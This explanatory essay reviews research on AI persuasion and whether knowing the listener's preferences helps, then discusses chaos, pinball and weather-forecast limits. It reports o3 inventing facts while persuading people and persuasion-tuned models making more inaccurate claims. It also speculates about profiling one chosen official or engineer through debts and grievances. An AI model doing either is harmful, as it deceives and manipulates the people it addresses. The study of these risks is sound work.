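The target initially prefers C. The persuader wins by disclosing the missing facts about A and C and keeping quiet about B. If the persuader discloses everything, the target chooses B and the persuader loses. The facts the persuader needs to disclose depend on what the target likes and already knows, and the researchers varied both from game to game.

The persuader can see what the target knows and likes in the "revealed" condition, but not in the "hidden" condition. There are 27 possible combinations of likes and dislikes and 126 ways to choose four missing facts out of nine, so the persuader lacks at most about 12 bits of information. It can get all of them with two questions, by asking what the target knows about the proposals and how the target feels about each effect.

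A persuader who discloses facts at random will rarely win. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two spoil the result and five don't matter. If the persuader makes *n* random disclosures, possibly repeating itself, the chance of winning is

$$P = \left(\tfrac{7}{9}\right)^n\left[1-2\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\right)^n+\left(\tfrac{5}{7}\right)^n\right]$$

The first factor is the chance of disclosing neither harmful fact, and the second is the chance of then disclosing both necessary ones. Their product is highest, at 7.5%, with six disclosures.

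### A target that answers only when asked

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this game to compare people with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The targets were a bot, people playing assigned roles, and people with their own preferences. The bot always chose the proposal with the highest score, answered questions truthfully and never volunteered information.

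| Target | Persuader | Success, hidden | Success, revealed | Questions per hidden game | Facts disclosed per hidden game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | o3 | 6% | 65% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Bot | People | 29% | 22% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| People in roles | o3 | 51% | 66% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People in roles | People | 34% | 35% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People as themselves | o3 | 43% | 94% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| People as themselves | People | 37% | 54% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

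Against the bot, seeing the target's knowledge and preferences raised o3's success rate by 59 percentage points. Human persuaders did slightly worse with this information, though that difference may be chance. They seem to have had trouble working out which facts would change the target's decision, which may be why the information didn't help them. o3 could work this out when it had the information, but it usually failed to collect the information itself.

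o3 did ask questions, but often too late. In one published dialogue, it opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and increasing public trust. It didn't ask whether the bot liked those things until its fourth message. The bot disliked both, so o3 had already given it two reasons to reject A. o3 then claimed that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as the others, but it had made this up, and the bot ignored it.

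Earlier models had the same weakness. In the 2025 study, Moore and colleagues found that in about 40% of games, people asked about everything the target knew and wanted. No language model did so in more than 23%. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games but did not reliably beat chance in the hidden ones.

Moore and colleagues think that o3 associates certain situations with certain arguments, whereas people have a model of how beliefs and desires cause a choice. They concede that o3 may instead be bad at planning several steps ahead or at keeping track of what it doesn't know, or may be unused to a partner that volunteers nothing. Errors by GPT-4o, which decided which facts and questions each message contained, are unlikely to explain the gap, because GPT-4o did the same job in the revealed games, where o3 did well.

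The remaining explanations are hard to tell apart, but they matter less for the question of missing facts. The information was freely available and took two questions to get, but o3 mostly failed to ask for it in time.

### When the target is a person

o3 succeeded in 51% of hidden games when people took the bot's place, up from 6%, although it asked almost no questions. Moore and colleagues told these people what to like and dislike, showed them the same partial facts the bot would have had, and paid them a bonus for choosing the best proposal. Human persuaders succeeded in 34% of hidden games. That difference from o3 could be due to chance, but o3 clearly did better than they did in the revealed games.

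These figures exclude 229 of the 413 games. Forty-seven were incomplete, and the researchers dropped another 182 because the target's first choice, made before any conversation, didn't fit the assigned preferences. Dropping those 182, about half of the completed games, left only 43 hidden and 35 revealed games with o3 as the persuader. The mismatched choices suggest that many people found the scoring difficult.

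In the last experiment, people took a survey about what they really wanted, and the persuader could try to change their values as well as fill gaps in their knowledge. In the revealed games, the persuader saw some of their survey answers. The 94% in the table comes from only 18 games, 17 of them successes. The researchers dropped about three-quarters of o3's completed games but only about half of the human persuaders', again because of first choices that didn't fit.

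When the dropped games are included, o3's lead over human persuaders becomes clear in the hidden games too, but its advantage from seeing the survey answers is no longer statistically significant. With role-players, that advantage was not significant with or without those games. So target-specific information made an enormous difference to o3 against the bot, but it isn't clear how much it helped against people. We would expect this if o3 had a general approach that worked on many human listeners, like argument C in the example of the speaker with three arguments.

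### Can rhetoric replace a model of the listener?

Moore and colleagues suggest that this general approach was largely rhetoric. People may respond to many confident, fluent arguments whether or not the arguments fit what they care about, much as a cold reader's memorized speech works on almost any client. To test this, the researchers worked out what the bot would have chosen after reading the same conversations with role-players whose beliefs and values were hidden. The bot would have chosen the persuader's proposal in 2% of o3's games, while the human role-players chose it in 51%.

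This rules out one simple alternative explanation, that people volunteered their preferences and o3 then disclosed the right facts. People did volunteer more than the bot did, but the right facts would have persuaded the bot too.

The human persuaders also succeeded far more often with real people (34%) than with the simulated bot (2%), so much of the effect probably comes from the listeners rather than from rhetoric. In 20% of all the role-playing games, the person and the simulated bot chose different proposals that had the same score. The bot always stuck with its original choice in a tie, while a person could do the persuader a favour without lowering their own score.

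In another 19% of games, the person chose differently from the bot and got a proposal that was better for them when all nine facts counted. This can happen because the persuader's proposal is sometimes better for the target than the target's first choice, as A is better than C in the example above. A target who simply trusted the persuader would then gain. The bot's choice was never better than the person's, so "susceptible to rhetoric" is a rather harsh description of these people.

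GPT-4o's errors may also have widened the gap. A researcher checked 74 messages by hand and found that GPT-4o had missed the disclosure in 8 of the 34 that contained one. A human target could have read and used a fact that the simulated bot never received. These errors probably account for only part of the gap, since the bot received enough facts for o3 to win 65% of the revealed games in the first experiment.

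The amount of argument doesn't seem to explain o3's success. Moore and colleagues propose that o3 persuaded its listeners by flooding them with information, but in their analysis the number of different facts disclosed did not predict success. Among the role-players, longer messages were associated with less success, after controlling for who the persuader was.

More worryingly, o3 may have persuaded people partly by inventing facts. In the game, each proposal only raises, lowers or doesn't affect three things. When someone asked how an ocean energy proposal would help marine life, o3 described slow, shielded turbines and a coral restoration fund that would receive a specific percentage of revenue. It told a role-player that a rival school lunch plan would waste 15–20% of the food. None of these details were in the game. The bot's rules gave them no weight, but a person had no way to check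 them. The researchers did not measure how often these inventions changed someone's mind.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested rhetoric directly in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 argue with people about claims, for example that social media makes people stupid, and asked each person for their level of agreement after every message. About half of the people barely changed their level of agreement, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back.

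A model then rated how much GPT-5's messages relied on logic, emotion and authority. Appeals to authority were associated with smaller changes of mind, both in 32 of these conversations and in 750 debates from an earlier experiment. Logic and emotion had no clear association with the size of the change, though emotional appeals were more common in conversations with the people who changed their minds most. These are only correlations, and GPT-5 may have cited authorities more often to people who were already resisting. Still, they give little support to the idea that one rhetorical style works on everyone.

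### Newer models

Models have improved a lot since o3, and newer ones may not share some of its weaknesses. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can give characters in a simulated building particular beliefs through actions alone. For example, a model can make a character wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard by letting them see it there, sending them out of the room and then moving the clock.

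GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of these tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its results varied more from one setting to another. On tasks that involved false beliefs, it did about as well at acting as at answering questions about a finished story, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far worse when it had to act. GPT-5's results make it less likely that language models in general are unable to plan how to change other people's beliefs. But the characters only watched what happened, and the model could work out from its own actions what they had seen, so it never had to ask them anything.

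Hidden preferences are still an obstacle for newer models. In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, tried to persuade simulated clients whose personality profiles they couldn't see. Most wrote good arguments, but even the best, GPT-5.1, averaged only 5.8 out of 9 for persuasion. In debates, giving the models the client's profile raised their persuasion scores by 18% on average. An inaccurate profile had little effect, so the gain came from accurate facts about the client and not just from a prompt to personalize.

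The models could recover some of this information from the conversation. One switched to a more scientific argument after a client mentioned being a lab technician. Han and colleagues also trained a separate model to infer the client's profile during the conversation, which improved persuasion without access to the real profile. However, an older DeepSeek model played all the clients and scored the results. In a check with five people, scores from conversations with real and simulated clients correlated only moderately. These results are much weaker evidence than the large trials of personalization with real listeners.

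Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, compared assistants that had to infer a user's personality trait with assistants that were told it. They simulated 9,000 conversations in which an assistant helped a user with one strong personality trait find a hotel or restaurant. The assistant received either no instructions about personality, an instruction to adapt to whatever the user revealed, or the name of the trait. Two other models then rated from 1 to 5 how well the assistant had adapted to the user.

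The average ratings were 2.22 without instructions, 2.70 with the instruction to adapt and 3.40 with the name of the trait. Inference therefore recovered about 40% of the gain from being told:

$$\frac{2.70-2.22}{3.40-2.22} \approx 0.41$$

The share depended heavily on how much the user revealed. For anxious users it was about three-quarters. Introverted users wrote only seven or eight words per turn, which gave the assistant very little to infer from, and the judges identified their trait no better than by guessing. The researchers did not check whether the assistant had identified the trait or was just reacting to the user's tone. Booking a table is also very different from persuading someone, and the three assistants (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B) were much less capable than the best models of 2026.

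Better adaptation didn't always make users happier. When the judges guessed which conversation the user would have found more satisfying, they preferred the assistant that had to infer the trait to the one that was told it, by 52% to 43%. The difference was largest for disagreeable users. Gemini and Qwen often became hostile when told that a user was disagreeable, and overall the judges preferred an assistant with no information about personality by 68% to 32%.

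## Political messages and debates: what personal data adds

In the debates with simulated clients, a profile of the client raised the models' persuasion scores by 18%. The gain was only about 5% in the largest trial with real listeners, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In its three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults took part and 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues.

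Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and then gave a new rating. The average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, so an effect of 9 means the conversation moved people 9 points towards the model's side on average.

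The researchers tried three ways of personalizing, meaning that they gave the persuader data about the person it was addressing:

- They added the participant's first rating, and the participant's own explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models further on about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Around half of these came with personal data, which now also included nine facts such as age, education, political party and trust in AI.
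- They trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model used the personal data to pick one.

Together these methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Hackenburg and colleagues made 11 separate estimates for different experiments and kinds of model, which ranged from −0.20 to 0.94. These are much less certain than the pooled estimate. The interval around the highest, for example, extends to 1.81.

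Personal data may have helped a little more when a reward model chose the replies. The average gain was about 0.67 points in those conditions and 0.36 in the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Facts about the issue

Several other changes made a larger difference than personal data did.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the listener | +0.43 |
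| Ten times as much computing in training | +1.59 |
| Instruction to supply facts and evidence | +2.29 |
| Reward model, for open-weight models | +2.32 |
| GPT-4o conversation instead of a 200-word message | +2.94 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 |

The figure for computing comes from a line fitted to all the models. Among models that AI companies had trained for conversation using their own methods, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably about the same size, so most of the gap between them must come from how OpenAI trained each one after its main training.

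The researchers randomly assigned eight instructions, including the one to supply facts, and used a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible as the baseline. Two instructions that focused on the listener made the model less persuasive than the baseline did. "Deep canvassing", in which the model draws out the listener's views before it argues, lowered persuasion by 1.53 points, and appealing to the listener's moral values lowered it by 0.78 points.

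Another instruction described all the strategies and let the model choose. This raised persuasion by 1.37 points, less than telling every model to supply facts. If people had needed very different strategies, and the models could pick the right one for each person, letting the models choose should have worked better. Supplying facts seems to have been much like argument C in the example of the speaker with three arguments. But Hackenburg and colleagues caution that methods such as deep canvassing may work better for human persuaders, perhaps because people find AI less empathetic. Asking questions also uses up turns in a short conversation.

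The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation and called this number its information density. Instructions that produced more claims usually persuaded more people, and each extra claim corresponded to an average increase of 0.30 points. Differences in information density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between conditions.

The number of claims can't fully explain the effect. In the first experiment's conversations on a wide range of issues, the instruction to supply facts added about six claims and 2.65 points. In the third experiment, it added 17 claims but only 2.81 points. Telling models to show that other people agreed produced about 12 claims per conversation in the third experiment but persuaded slightly less than the basic instruction, which produced four. The researchers randomized the instructions, not the number of claims, so something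 else about the fact-filled conversations may have helped too.

### The cost in accuracy

Many of the extra claims were false. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to supply facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

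The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people's views by 15.9 points on average. These combinations made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

Inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. One model that was told to use made-up information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 20 or more facts in a few minutes may run out of true ones. If so, it could have been nearly as persuasive without the inaccurate claims if it had been given more facts about the issue, which would be easier to provide than facts about every listener.

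### What a model knows without a profile

A model without personal data still had relevant information. Its training covered the arguments people in general make about a subject and which ones they find convincing, and it also had what the participant wrote. If someone objects to wind farms because they spoil the view, the model can answer that objection without data on the person's age or party.

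The 200-word messages help to separate these two sources. Each message was the same for every reader, whatever their view on the issue, so the model had no information about the individual reader. GPT-4o's messages still moved people by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9, about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation with the same model.

Hearing the listener's replies could explain at most the other third, and some of that probably came from the extra time and facts in a conversation. This extra effect also may not last. A month later, people who had talked with GPT-4o about one of the first ten issues were still 3.2 points closer to its side than the control group, compared with 3.0 points for those who had only read a message.

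The reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations with other people, also shows how useful population knowledge can be. It made open-weight models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. It made the companies' own models only 0.63 points more persuasive, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice among them to matter much.

The trials therefore show that a profile adds little when a model already has the listener's replies and general knowledge of people, but not that a persuader could do without either.

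### GPT-4 in timed debates

Earlier experiments had made personalization look more powerful. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reports that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological traits affected their attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health. In the best-known experiment, described in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people in the United States debated either GPT-4 or another person.

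The researchers randomly assigned each participant to argue for or against a proposition, for example that students should wear school uniforms. Both debaters wrote an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion, which took ten minutes in total. In some debates the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

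The main comparison was with debates between two people who had no data about each other.

| Opponent | Change in the odds of agreeing more with the opponent | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

An 81% increase in the odds means a smaller percentage increase in the chance. If a participant had a 50% chance of reaching a certain level of agreement after debating a person, the chance would be about 64% after debating GPT-4 with personal data.

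The table compares each kind of opponent with a human, so the fact that only the first row is statistically significant does not show that personal data made the difference. Comparing GPT-4 with personal data directly to GPT-4 without it gives an increase of 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. Salvi and colleagues originally reported a p-value of 0.04 for this comparison, but in September 2026 they corrected it to 0.07 and withdrew the claim that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperforms GPT-4 without it.

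This leaves little conflict with the British trial. The debates are good evidence that GPT-4 with personal data beat ordinary people at this task, which the British trial did not test, but weak evidence about what the data added. There were only 150 debates of each kind with GPT-4, and in a simpler analysis of the 1-to-5 ratings the margin of error was 0.24, or 6% of the scale. A gain of 0.43 points out of 100 would be far too small to detect.

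Personal data could still be more useful in a debate than in an open conversation. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose what to mention. A persuader with room for only one argument has more need to know which one will work. GPT-4's writing style hardly differed with and without the data, and the researchers suspect that the data affected which issues it raised. But the models in the British trial received much better data, including the person's own reasons, and gained very little from it.

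### Tailoring to the wrong person

A persuader that relies on a profile also risks using a wrong one. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured this risk in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, using appeals for cancer charities. They sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant saw six short posts, written by GPT-4.5 or by people, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's group, and some were tailored to the opposite group, so an older, religious, right-wing man might see a post meant for young, secular, left-wing women.

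In the first of the two experiments, with 658 participants, tailoring posts to the right group did not significantly increase donations, and tailoring them to the wrong group reduced donations. In the second, with 642 participants, tailoring to the right group helped. Those posts received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for posts tailored to the wrong group.

People's opinions of the posts were more consistent. In both experiments, participants found GPT-4.5's posts for the wrong group less persuasive than its generic ones, and its posts for the right group no more persuasive. In the second experiment, the average ratings out of 7 were 4.94 for generic posts, 4.93 for the right group and 4.55 for the wrong group. A charity going by these ratings would do best to ignore even a perfect profile, but one going by the second experiment's donations should use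 the profile even if it is often wrong.

Donations are the better measure because they cost people money, though tailoring raised them by only about a quarter of a cent per post. The wrong profiles were the opposite of the truth in almost every respect, whereas a real profile is more likely to have one mistake, which might do less harm.

### Heart rate and pupil size

A profile provides information about someone before a conversation, and sensors can provide more during it. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each participant had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the participant had chosen. In two of these conversations, the model received a summary of the measurements after each reply. The researchers told participants about this only after the second conversation.

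Before participants knew, they rated the model's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Over all four conversations, participants shifted 0.57 points further towards the model's position on a seven-point scale when it had the measurements. They moved at least one point towards the model's position in 53% of conversations with the measurements and 26% of those without.

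An extra 0.57 points is about 9.5% of the scale, more than 20 times the gain from personal data in the British trial. But the estimate is very uncertain, and its confidence interval goes down to 0.06 points, or 1% of the scale. All 24 participants came through university channels.

It also isn't clear that the measurements themselves made the model more persuasive. When the model received them, it was also told to infer the person's emotional state, choose a tone and adapt its reply, instructions it didn't otherwise get. It asked fewer questions when it had both the measurements and the instructions, with question marks in 68% of its replies compared with 92%. Perhaps people were more impressed by a chatbot that made firm statements. The researchers could test whether the measurements mattered by secretly giving the model another person's heart rate. If it persuaded people just as well, the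 instructions would be responsible.

The two trials that suggest large gains from information about the listener both kept the model's messages very short. GPT-4 Turbo could write at most two sentences at a time, and GPT-4 had a similar limit in the debates. This fits the idea that such information helps a persuader more when there is less room to argue. However, the donation posts were short too, and tailoring them had mixed results. Both conversation trials were also small, and small trials often produce large estimates by chance. An experiment that varied message length and personal data separately would help settle the question.

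### Persuading one chosen person

All these results are averages. A political campaign needs averages because it doesn't matter which voters change their minds. They are much less useful to someone who has to persuade a particular judge, or the one engineer who can open a locked system.

Hackenburg and colleagues take the small gain from personalization as support for the view that people respond to messages in similar ways. That is reasonable, but the same average could hide large differences. If personal data added 8.6 points for one listener in 20 and nothing for the others, the average gain would also be 0.43 points. The data would then hardly matter to a campaign, but it could double the effect for someone whose chosen target was one of those few listeners.

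These trials also used fairly ordinary personal data. None tested the kinds of facts someone might look for to win over a particular official, such as debts, loyalties, grievances or a friend whose advice the official trusts. The trials measured what models from 2025 or earlier gained from certain profiles, and a more capable model may gain more from a better profile.

The trials also didn't test people who were determined not to be persuaded. In the British trial, people who had initially disagreed moved 26.1 points in the most persuasive conditions, more than the average participant did. But they were rating policies on a scale, and few can have had much at stake. Someone who disagrees with a policy on railways isn't necessarily trying to resist persuasion. In the American debates, the advantage of GPT-4 with personal data was no longer statistically significant on the topics people felt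 most strongly about, although that result rests on only a third of the debates.

Participants in all of these trials had also agreed to take part, and most were paid crowd workers. Weighting the British results to match the population's age, sex and education hardly changed them, so the main problem isn't who took part. The British participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, and most stayed much longer, but they had signed up for a study and set aside the time. Outside a study, a person who suspects that a chatbot is trying to manipulate them can close the window early in the conversation.

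A persuader who targets a particular person may also have much more time. Most of these conversations lasted ten minutes or less, which is long enough to present facts but not to form a friendship. Over several months, a system could learn what the person cares about and try one approach after another. Each failed attempt would reveal something about them, but it might also make them more wary.

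## Pinball and the weather: when the needed facts cannot be measured

Someone who studies a person for months can keep collecting useful facts about them. In a chaotic system, better measurements help surprisingly little, because small errors in them grow exponentially:

$$\text{error}(t) = \text{error}(0)\,e^{\lambda t}$$

The constant *λ* sets how fast errors grow, and the formula holds as long as they are still small. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some size *E*, it lasts for a time

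$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{E}{\text{error}(0)}$$

The time a prediction stays accurate grows with the logarithm of its starting accuracy, so each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same amount of time. *Shadowing the rotating annulus. Part I* (2019) reports this pattern in a simulated fluid, measuring how long a predicted path stayed close to the true one.

Suppose the error in a pinball's position grows fivefold with every bounce. An error of one micrometre then reaches a centimetre in about six bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely, to within a nanometre, adds only about four bounces. The ball's path follows from facts that already exist, unlike a number drawn at random, but nobody can measure those facts precisely enough to predict the path far ahead.

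### The AI Impacts investigation

The fivefold figure comes from Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, part of an investigation into chaos by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Heninger imagined a frictionless table with three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius (*R*) and at least 5 centimetres apart (*L*). A ball that arrives slightly off its expected line hits the curved edge at a slightly different angle, and the reflection doubles that difference. The expected and actual paths then move further apart on the way to the next disk. An error *d* therefore becomes at least

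$$\frac{2L}{R}\,d = 5d$$

After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 centimetres, enough for the ball to miss a disk entirely. Quantum uncertainty affects heavy objects much less than light ones, and for an 80-gram steel ball it would allow an error of only about 10<sup>−17</sup> metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. Even this precision would extend the prediction only to about 22 bounces. Heninger's limit of 12 bounces for any intelligence is too low because it assumes that quantum mechanics forbids placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom.

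Tiny outside forces also matter. *The Structure of Opacity* cites the physicist Michael Berry's calculation that the gravity of people standing near a billiard table makes even ideal balls unpredictable after six or seven collisions. The gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe has the same effect on the molecules in a box of gas after about 50 collisions.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use such cases to argue that some tasks have a "low ceiling", meaning that even unlimited intelligence can't do them well. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. People already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence couldn't do better. It could play chess much better than people do. In pinball, neither people nor a superintelligence can plan many bounces ahead.

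The investigation also looked for chaos in traffic, food webs, financial markets, solar storms and the human brain. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers flashed a light at a retina. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responded the same way to every flash. Above nine, its response repeated only every second flash, and above 12 only every fourth. Above 15, it became chaotic. Recordings of the whole brain are clearly chaotic during epileptic seizures, but researchers disagree about whether normal brain activity is chaotic.

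AI Impacts infers that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second, at least where the brain is chaotic. A superintelligence therefore couldn't find the perfect message by testing thousands on a simulated copy of its target. This is a good argument against exact simulation, but a weaker one against the possibility of persuasion. Someone's opinions and habits can stay the same for years even though their nerve impulses may be unpredictable, and in the British trial a single written message influenced many readers without any simulation of them.

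### The two-week limit

Meteorologists have long held that nobody can forecast the weather day by day more than about two weeks ahead. They usually credit this limit to Edward Lorenz, who introduced the idea of the butterfly effect. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) instead traces the estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, in which errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

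In 1969 Lorenz gave a reason to think that no measurements could overcome the limit. Errors in small features, such as individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large weather systems and then spread to them. Each improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by less than the one before, which is worse than the simple formula implies. If the first improvement added a week, the next half a week, the next a quarter of a week and so on, the total gain would never exceed two weeks. More recent simulations suggest limits of 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and over 20 days within them.

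### Forecasts corrected in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. Every forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which always contains errors. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes this estimate by combining observations with an earlier short-range forecast, as its *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains.

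Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from a past date and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. They calculated which small changes to the starting estimate would have made the forecast more accurate, and repeated this many times, gradually extending the forecast. For 732 starting times in 2020, the changes reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86%, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 cases, they fitted the starting estimate to 32 days of weather. By a common standard, these forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

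Nobody could have made such forecasts at the time, because the corrections depended on later weather. But GraphCast itself did not change, so the result, taken at face value, means that the model was already capable of forecasting the weather nearly a month ahead and lacked only an accurate starting state. Nearly all of the missing information was specific to the day, since errors fell by only 1–2% when Vonich and Hakim added the average correction to every starting estimate.

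One objection is that the corrections may have compensated for GraphCast's own mistakes. When the researchers gave the same corrected starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, its error fell by at most 21%, at four days, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Part of this gap may be because Pangu-Weather could use only some of the corrected data.

Vonich and Hakim tested the objection in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026). Adjusting GraphCast in hindsight, while leaving the starting state alone, reduced its error over ten days by 76%. Adjusting only the starting state reduced it by 79%, and adjusting both reduced it by 80%. We therefore can't tell from a large improvement in hindsight whether a forecast lacked facts or good reasoning.

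They then accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. By a different measure of error, these changes improved GraphCast by 31%, compared with 79% for unrestricted changes, and improved Pangu-Weather by 21%. Better measurements would probably help both models, but much less than the first study suggested. Vonich and Hakim now doubt their earlier conclusion that the atmosphere is predictable for 30 days, because the corrections may have fitted peculiarities of one month's weather.

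Physicists also object that AI weather models don't have a realistic butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, blame the training data, which leave out small, fast features of the atmosphere. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, six, three and one hours. In the one-hour version, tiny errors grew quickly, more like they do in physics models, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

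Ignoring small features seems to make the forecasts better. The 24-hour model can learn their average effect on large weather systems without picking up their fast-growing errors. But this makes it risky to use such a model to measure how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. GraphCast's forecasts may stay close to the real weather for a month partly because the model lacks the disturbances that make the atmosphere hard to predict.

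Newer models that produce many possible forecasts don't clearly solve the problem. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of them on one starting date and found that they did not reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors well. NeuralGCM showed this most clearly. The other three started with so much small-scale variation that it had little room to grow.

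In their original defence, Vonich and Hakim argued that their forecasts matched the real weather, not another simulation, so small disturbances may affect large weather patterns less than the theory predicts. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) similarly argues that the two-week limit applies to forecasts of the whole atmosphere, while slow, large-scale patterns may be predictable for longer. This may be true, but the 30-day result is no longer strong evidence for it.

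### AI forecasts in 2026

Better reasoning has still reduced how much data forecasters need. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an older estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would take about 10<sup>30</sup> years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to today. AI models learn general patterns instead, and about 40 years of records have been enough for them to rival the best physics models.

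In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, a Google DeepMind model's five-day forecasts missed storms' positions by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main US physics model (Jacobs, 2025, *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*). The comparison left out ECMWF's physics model, historically among the best. In September 2026 Google introduced WeatherNext 3, which beat both the US and the European systems on temperature, wind speed and humidity (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Google Unveils WeatherNext 3 AI Model For More Accurate Weather Forecasts*). Semafor's *AI weather startup outperforms official forecasts* reports that the company WindBorne's five-day forecasts are as accurate as leading physics models' one-day forecasts.

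Some of this progress may come from better measurements. For example, WeatherNext 3 can use hourly satellite observations, and WindBorne flies its own weather balloons. But five-day forecasts can get much better even if there is a two-week limit on forecasting.

### Steering instead of predicting

Heninger argues that a player who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. Readers objected to this in the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. One pointed out that professionals can keep a ball in play for days by catching it on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that returns it to them, so it rarely reaches the chaotic part of the table. Heninger describes the same technique, but it undermines the conclusion, because it lets players score highly even though chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict the ball.

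A player who could nudge the ball after every bounce wouldn't need to avoid the disks. If each nudge brought the ball to within 1 millimetre of the intended path, the error could grow to about 5 millimetres by the next bounce, and the next nudge would reduce it again. Without nudges, a player planning 1,000 bounces ahead would need to know the starting position to about 700 more decimal places. The nudging player still needs at least log₂5 (about 2.3) bits of information per bounce, but can collect them during the game.

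Frequent corrections can therefore replace a long forecast. In experimental fusion reactors, engineers use them to confine chaotic plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. Sometimes a controller can work without measurements. If a motor shakes the pivot of an upside-down pendulum fast enough, the pendulum stays upright even though nothing tracks its position.

AI Impacts points out, however, that a controller must be able to apply the right kind of push before the errors grow too large. If disturbances in a brain begin with single molecules, nobody can correct them by talking. A persuader can still adjust each message to the listener's last reply, but only while the conversation lasts.

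The weather is also hard to steer. One commenter reasoned that if a butterfly's wings can cause a hurricane, flapping wings somewhere else could stop one. Perhaps they could, but choosing the right flap would require predicting its effects weeks ahead, which chaos prevents. By the time the effects are predictable, a much stronger push is needed.

### Averages and tolerant plans

Another option is to forecast averages. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next March, but weather records show how often it rains there in March. This is enough to decide which crops to plant, but not to choose a dry day for a wedding.

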